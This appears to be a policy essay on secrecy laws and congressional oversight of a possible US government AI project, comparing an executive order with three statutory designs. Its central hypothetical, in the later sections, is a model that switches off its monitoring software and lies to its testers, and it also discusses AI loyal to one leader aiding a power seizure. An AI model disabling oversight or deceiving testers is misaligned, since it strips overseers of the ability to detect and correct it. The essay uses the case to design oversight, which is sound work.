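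Prosecution after publication would avoid the rules on prior restraint, but the nuclear record suggests it would be rare, partly because trials can expose further secrets. When the government arrested Ben-Ami Kadish in 2008 for passing documents, some containing Restricted Data, to an Israeli agent, prosecutors charged him with espionage rather than with violating the Atomic Energy Act.

### Authority from Congress, and the time it takes to use it

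The executive could not set up such a scheme without Congress. Under the major questions doctrine, courts require clear authorisation from Congress before an agency regulates something of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher find no existing law that would allow an agency to classify private AI research. The most likely candidate, the Defense Production Act, lets a president secure supplies for national defence, but they doubt that courts would let him use it to restrict publication. An AI secrecy statute would therefore give the President a new power over private research, even if it also controlled the government's own project.

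Congress would probably leave the details to an agency, which would have to make rules. Mark and Scher describe the usual timetable. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) can take up to 90 days to review a proposed rule. The public then has 30 to 60 days to comment, or as many as 180 if the rule is complex. The agency must answer the comments, and OMB can take another 90 days to review the final version. These steps can take seven months to a year, not counting the time the agency spends writing.

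Collecting the same information from ten or more companies requires separate approval. Mark and Scher estimate that this takes up to 208 days, although the steps they list add up to 268 if OMB's last review is included. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds in a year, so a limit based on computing could be badly out of date by the day it took effect.

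Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from much of this procedure. Exceptions already exist for military and foreign affairs and for emergencies, so the request is not outlandish. But public comment is one of the few chances for outsiders to object before officials change secrecy rules, as they did when the Energy Department planned to let its classification rules expire. A better compromise might let an agency impose a restriction immediately for a short period but require the full procedure to extend it.

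### The draft treaty's research controls

The most detailed proposal for controlling AI research comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California non-profit that thinks superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction. Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Because better algorithms would steadily weaken those limits, the treaty would also restrict AI research.

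Article VIII covers methods that would significantly advance general-purpose AI toward superintelligence or sharply reduce the computing it needs. It also covers training spread across unmonitored sites, better AI chips and advances in making them. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay unrestricted. An international body would sort restricted work into "controlled" research, which governments must monitor, and "prohibited" research, which they must prevent. Countries could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research.

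The draft treaty cites the born secret rule as a precedent and acknowledges that the rule's constitutionality is unresolved. The resemblance is limited because the Atomic Energy Act hid bomb research from outsiders while the government continued it, whereas the treaty would stop the research it covers for everyone, including governments. A secret government project to build superintelligence would violate the treaty. Advocates of secrecy for such a project therefore cannot use the treaty's main justification, that nobody should be doing the work.

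The draft treaty would also give officials more discretion over what is restricted. Congress fixed the scope of Restricted Data by law, but the treaty's international body could widen or narrow the definition of restricted research. A fixed definition would probably fail because the field moves so quickly. Yet officials in that body could outlaw a researcher's previously lawful project without any vote in Congress.

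Each country would need an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, penalise violations and receive reports of accidental discoveries. Inspectors could interview researchers and track where they worked, and American and Chinese auditors could work inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse such powers, but argue that the present course is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. Their argument depends on superintelligence being both near and likely to concentrate power, so readers who doubt either claim have much less reason to accept the controls.

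In a 2026 paper, Scher asks whether anyone could verify such a ban and lists 28 possible methods. Some would also be useful under a domestic statute, including review before publication (which the Atomic Energy Act does not require of private citizens), automated checks of a company's code, secure workplaces without personal devices, and rewards for whistleblowers. He thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would be the best ways to find hidden projects. He guesses that making the research a crime would cut effort on it to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative.

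Scher thinks the hardest problem is a secret data centre. It would become harder if AI systems could do most of the research, because a hidden project would then need computers but few human experts who might reveal it. Scher is uncertain whether verification would work. He also warns that officials could use verification methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Whistleblower channels carry little of that risk, but many other methods would need very careful safeguards.

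## Who would oversee a secret AI project under a statute

In 1946 Congress specified who would oversee the nuclear programme in the same law that made nuclear information secret. People who have planned a government AI project have mostly given less attention to which members of Congress would know what was happening inside it.

### Plans for a national project

The best-known call for such a project came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Chessen and Martell (2025) report in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* that in November 2024 the commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental work. The comparison bodes poorly for oversight, since only a handful of senior members of Congress learned any of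 the Manhattan Project's secrets during the war.

In *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report from the firm Gladstone AI, Harris and Harris (2025) consider how to run a project to build superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people at every task. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including laboratory staff, former intelligence officers and constitutional lawyers. Most of the report is about security, but one chapter covers oversight. They fear that a political appointee with a four-year term could end up with more power than any leader in history. They want checks in place before anyone needs them, and a way to halt the work if security, control of the AI or oversight begins to fail.

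Their most practical advice is for overseers to talk directly and constantly with the project's researchers. They had heard complaints from people in government and at AI companies that company policy teams filter what officials hear. They also want whistleblower protections and a duty to report problems.

Harris and Harris also draw on the nuclear chain of command, in which commanders below the President sometimes hold authority to launch. Similarly, a few people in an AI project could make narrow, urgent decisions, while other decisions went to someone more accountable to voters. But the nuclear chain of command is a poor model for restraining a president, because it exists mainly to carry out a president's order quickly and reliably, and the President needs nobody's agreement to give one. Harris and Harris leave open how many people should approve a major decision and how to remove a leader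 who has been compromised.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes an overseer in more detail, without taking a position on whether the government should run such a project. Congress would create a board of civilian technical experts with legal power to approve or block the training of larger models and the use of new models for research inside the project. Before each major stage, the technical teams would have to show that continuing was safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree.

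Hastings-Woodhouse proposes appointing the AI board in roughly the way the government appoints the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which reviews safety at the Energy Department's weapons sites. The President chooses up to five experts, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. The department must give these experts access and respond to their recommendations, but it can reject the recommendations. She wants the AI board's decisions to be binding.

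With that extra power, the board would probably lose its independence. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president could almost certainly dismiss the members of a board that can stop a government programme, though perhaps not the members of a board that only inspects and reports. Congress would also depend on the board, executive branch officials or internal auditors to pass on what the technical teams told them, because the teams would report to those three groups.

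Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* is mainly about a different danger, that a leader could use government AI systems to seize power or weaken the checks on it. Those checks depend partly on people refusing orders, as several South Korean commanders did during the 2024 constitutional crisis, and AI systems trained to be loyal to one person might not refuse.

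Forethought, a research organisation, expects that a government would design an AI project during a crisis, when officials tend to use whatever plan already exists. It wants someone to write a "coup-proof" plan now, with a board drawn from several groups, outside audits and an expiry date. It also suggests keeping logs of government AI use as federal records and automatically alerting a court or a congressional committee to suspicious AI behaviour. These alerts would not need the consent of the project's head, but someone would have to decide what triggers them, and the head could press the project's engineers to set the threshold high.

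### The case against training in secret

Chessen, a fellow at the RAND Corporation, and Martell, a former chief AI officer of the Defense Department, would rather copy Apollo, the public, civilian Moon programme. Apollo and the Manhattan Project each cost about 0.4 percent of national output a year, a share worth around $100 billion today. Chessen and Martell argue that secret, centralised development would concentrate power and make the public suspicious of AI, much as the association with weapons damaged trust in nuclear power. They also expect attempts to keep AGI knowledge secret to fail, because the technology behind language models has been spreading around the world since 2017. They would still protect valuable models from theft.

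Secrecy could also make accidents more likely. In a secret project, perhaps a few dozen cleared people would judge whether a new system was safe to use. Many of them would have helped build it and would want it to succeed, and outsiders who might notice a mistake could not examine the evidence. The Soviet Union knew far more about the wartime bomb than most members of Congress did, so secrecy may also hide a project from critics at home better than from foreign governments.

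Disclosing some information would help rivals, as supporters of secrecy argue. A description of a training method could save a competitor months of work, but news that a model deceived its testers would not help anyone build a model. The existence of a large project is probably not worth trying to hide. Everyone Harris and Harris asked agreed that such a project would use so much energy that it could not be concealed from adversaries.

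### Bills and proposals of 2026

No proposal made public in 2026 appears to copy the 1946 design, in which one law created a secrecy rule, an agency to run the programme and a joint congressional committee to oversee it.

A joint select committee is the option closest in form to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* presents such a committee as a response to the danger of automating AI research. But select committees are usually temporary, and Congress decides case by case whether they may send bills to the floor, so a joint select committee on AI could be much weaker than the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy.

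Senators Ben Ray Luján and Ruben Gallego each asked Senate leaders in September for a Senate-only select committee. Keith (2026), in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*, reports that Luján's version would hold hearings, recommend policy and coordinate the work of existing committees without replacing them. Luján did not specify its members or jurisdiction. A committee that shares every subject with other committees would lack the control over legislation that made officials cooperate with the Joint Committee.

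House Democrats were also considering a select committee if they won the House, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Democrats won both chambers in November, so they may soon be able to create one. Earlier AI working groups and committees produced road maps and basic proposals but did not advance bills further.

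Other bills would regulate companies. Under the Frontier Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, a new under secretary of commerce would license outside assessors of AI companies. The commerce secretary could suspend a company's development work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

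A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar goes further. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI work until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment. Under both bills, the officials in charge might restrain a reckless company, but because they would answer to the President, they would be badly placed to stop a project the President wanted.

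Other proposals in Congress would create bodies to advise on AI or study it. A bill described in Congress Docket's *119 s 2604* would create an AGI steering committee of senior Defense Department officials, which could coordinate a project but not oversee it for Congress. Another, described in Congress Docket's *119 s 2938*, would set up an AI testing programme in the Energy Department, partly to give Congress data for oversight. A bipartisan House bill would create a commission on AI and the economy that would report to Congress, according to MeriTalk.

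*A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) calls for a bipartisan commission of public and private members to work out what government should do, and cites the 9/11 Commission as a precedent. Such a commission could design an overseer but would be poorly suited to serve as one, because such commissions normally report and then dissolve.

### Military or civilian control

The duty to inform Congress currently depends on which agency does the work, so it matters who would run the project. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a three-hour online workshop where six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy considered this question. They focused on the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold, assuming someone in the United States builds it by the end of 2035.

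On average they gave a 34 percent chance that a government-led project would build it, meaning that the government decided when to start and stop development and acquired the finished system. If such a project did build it, they put the chance of military or intelligence control at 46 percent and of civilian control at 54 percent. The experts put the chance of military or intelligence control at 53 percent, and the forecasters put it at 40 percent. Multiplying the averages gives roughly a 16 percent chance that a military or intelligence project would build it, an 18 percent chance that a civilian government project would, and a 66 percent chance that neither would.

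Four participants thought that a project meant to protect national security would naturally go to a security agency, and three mentioned the Defense Department's large budget. But participants also suggested that military control might look bad or keep out foreign researchers, and that the Energy Department has more experience with very large computers. The organisers had collected groups of past American technology projects, and a simple average across the groups gave a 77 percent chance of military or intelligence control. The participants did not see this figure.

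Eleven people's guesses are too few to distinguish 46 percent from 54, so Congress should not assume that a particular agency will run the project when it designs oversight. It should attach the duty to inform to the project itself. In 1950, only the Atomic Energy Commission had that duty, and officials kept its chairman out of a strategy review partly because of it. The duty should also cover contractors, because participants thought the most likely form of government-led project was one in which the government coordinated several laboratories.

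### Four designs and one hidden test

Congress could leave a secret AI project under the present executive order, or pass one of three kinds of statute:

| Design | What is secret | Who must hear of a dangerous test result | Who could hide it | Effect on private research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order with existing committees | Whatever officials classify under the order | Depends on the agency running the project | The project's head, perhaps for months | Little, unless the government owns, funds or controls the work |
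| Statute without a dedicated committee | A class of AI information defined by Congress | Every committee with jurisdiction | The head, by giving each committee only part of the story | Potentially large |
| Statute with a joint committee | The same class | The joint committee | The head, if the researchers stay silent, and later the committee itself | Potentially large |
| Narrow secrecy with wide disclosure | A short list, such as model weights and security arrangements | The relevant committees, then the public | An official willing to sign a false justification | Small if the list stays short |

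To see how they differ, suppose a government project tests a new model before using it for research. The model switches off the software that monitors it and lies to the testers about it. The project's head thinks the engineers can fix this in two months, fears that Congress would cut the budget if it found out, and orders everyone to keep quiet.

### The test under an executive order

If the Energy Department ran the project, the Secretary's duty to keep the responsible committees "fully and currently informed" would seem to cover it, although the department's lawyers could argue that Congress meant the duty for nuclear work. If an intelligence agency ran it, the 1980 duty to inform the intelligence committees would probably apply, with its allowance for protecting sensitive sources and methods. If the Defense Department ran it, the duty to report on nuclear work would not cover ordinary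 AI work, and Congress would have to rely on more general reporting rules for secret military programmes.

The head could therefore argue that a failed test is a routine engineering matter. Defense officials made a similar argument to the Joint Committee in the 1950s. The head could also use need-to-know rules to limit how many people heard about the test.

An engineer could go to the agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog who can demand records and investigate complaints. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the Secretary of Defense must report the Defense Department inspector general's findings to Congress twice a year. On that timetable, Congress might not hear about the test until months after the project had started using the model.

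The law protects contractor staff who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but such a danger is hard to prove when a model has misbehaved only in a test. Under an executive order, then, Congress could easily learn of the test too late to affect what the project did with the model.

### The test under a statute without a dedicated committee

Congress could instead require the project's head to report serious test failures to every committee with jurisdiction within, say, three days. Failing to report would then break the law, and an engineer who told a committee would be helping to enforce it. Congress could also adopt a proposal, cited by Hastings-Woodhouse, to protect anyone who speaks up with a "reasonable belief" that doing so would make a catastrophe less likely.

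The head would have the best chance of hiding the result by dividing it among committees. Luján lists national security, cybersecurity, biotechnology, energy, communications, finance and employment among the AI subjects that different committees handle. The head could describe a software fault to one committee and ask another for money to improve monitoring. Both accounts would be true, but neither would reveal that the model had lied to its testers. Each committee might also assume that another was handling the matter. Congress has had this problem with nuclear information since it divided the Joint Committee's work in 1977.

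The statute's secrecy rules could also apply to private companies. If the definition of secret information was broad, researchers who found the same behaviour in their own company's model might commit a crime by publishing the finding. Of the four designs, a broad secrecy statute without a dedicated committee gives officials the most new power and adds the least oversight.

A duty to inform Congress does not require the project to wait for permission, which officials might say it cannot do in a race with China. Reporting can also be fast. In 1959 the government set up a special system for sending urgent intelligence to the President and other top officials. Within a year, the time a warning took to reach the White House fell from nine and a half hours to less than one, according to Hastings-Woodhouse.

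The project's staff could also stop a dangerous model without waiting for Congress. Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of the technical staff halt a training run immediately, but longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. She accepts that a saboteur could misuse this power, but thinks requiring senior approval after an hour would limit the harm. Rules that make officials wait before acting would slow the project, so Congress should probably reserve them for irreversible steps, such as giving a model to an ally.

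### The test under a joint committee

With a joint committee, the head would have to report the whole result to one group of members. The committee's staff could also visit the project and question its engineers regularly, as Harris and Harris recommend. The head could hide the test only if everyone who knew about it kept quiet or lied when asked.

Once the committee knew, its members could summon the project's head to a closed hearing, delay the project's annual authorisation or write new safety conditions into it. They could not order the project to stop, because since *Chadha* that would require a law, which the President could veto. But few project heads would want to lose the trust of the people who write their budget.

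But the members might decide to help the head hide the result. A committee that mainly wanted to beat China could conclude that the news would only help the project's critics. As with the old Joint Committee, rules against lobbying would not prevent this.

Congress could reserve seats for members who also serve on committees concerned with civil liberties or public safety, and limit how long anyone serves. It could also require the committee to tell both houses about serious test failures. The most useful rule would probably let the senior member of either party demand a document without a vote. One sceptic could then obtain the test report even if the other seventeen members preferred not to see it. These rules would not guarantee that any sceptic served, because party leaders would still choose the members.

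A second objection is that Congress lacks the technical knowledge to oversee an AI project. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, wants Congress to rebuild the Office of Technology Assessment, which it had until 1995. Forethought suggests the same, along with fellowships that bring technical experts into Congress. The committee's staff would need to understand a test report well enough to know what to ask next, but they would not need to match the project's researchers. The Joint Committee managed with a staff of about twenty.

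Hastings-Woodhouse suggests recruiting overseers from the government's AI standards centre and from independent groups such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. She warns that few people know both AI and auditing, and that many accomplished AI researchers have never studied catastrophic risks. Congress would therefore have to pay well and look beyond academic reputations, but this is much easier than fixing a committee whose members do not want to know about the project.

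Leaks are a more serious concern, but the committee would need to know only what the model did in the test, not its weights or training details. Committee staff could read sensitive reports at the project's offices and leave the copies there. Harris and Harris think China has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories already. If they are right, the committee's eighteen members would probably not be the project's main security risk.

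### The test under narrow secrecy

Congress could instead require secrecy for only a short list of things, such as model weights, security arrangements and instructions for making weapons. The project would have to give the committees a full report on any serious test failure within days and publish a summary within, say, a month.

The project's head could hide the test only by claiming that it fell within the list. That claim might be partly true, since describing exactly how the model switched off its monitoring could help an attacker do the same. Congress could let officials withhold that detail for a limited time, but not the fact that the test had failed. An official would have to send the committees a signed, written reason for withholding it, and the committees could later punish the official if the reason was false.

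Outside researchers could then look for the cause of the failure or explain why the planned repair would not work. Voters would also know that the project had a problem. But a foreign government would learn that the American project was in trouble and might speed up its own, and the public might overreact to a minor failure.

Narrow secrecy would leave most private research alone, but only people with security clearances could know some facts, so it would work best alongside a committee that could see them. Even people who want tight security have a reason to accept some publicity. Harris and Harris think a public commitment to democratic oversight would help the United States win allies in a race with China.

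Fairness is another reason for congressional oversight. A bipartisan House draft would require large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the government, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. If private companies must report such incidents, it is hard to see why a government project should be able to hide its own from Congress.

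### A president who orders silence

The hardest case is when the head tells the President about the test and the President orders everyone to keep quiet. The order might be legal if no reporting law clearly applied, but under any of the three statutes it would be illegal unless the President could show that the Constitution allowed him to withhold the information. Even then, a court might take months to decide, and the President could dismiss officials who disobeyed him and pardon those who helped him.

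Congress could still hold up money and nominations, but only if somebody in Congress suspected a problem. The law should include safeguards that work even when nobody does. For example, funding could lapse every three months unless the project's head certified in writing that the committees knew of every serious test failure. To hide a failure, the head would have to make a false statement to Congress, which a later administration could prosecute unless the President had issued a pardon.

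Automatic alerts like those Forethought proposes would make concealment even harder. The President could order engineers to disconnect them, but more people would then know about the order, and the committee might notice that the alerts had stopped.

Congress's control over funding would work best early on, while the project still needed chips and electricity for training. A finished model may be so cheap to run that Congress could not stop the President from using it by cutting the budget. Forethought expects Congress to have more reason to look for abuses when the President's opponents control it. When the President's party controls both houses, the minority's right to demand documents may be the only one of these powers that anyone wants to use.
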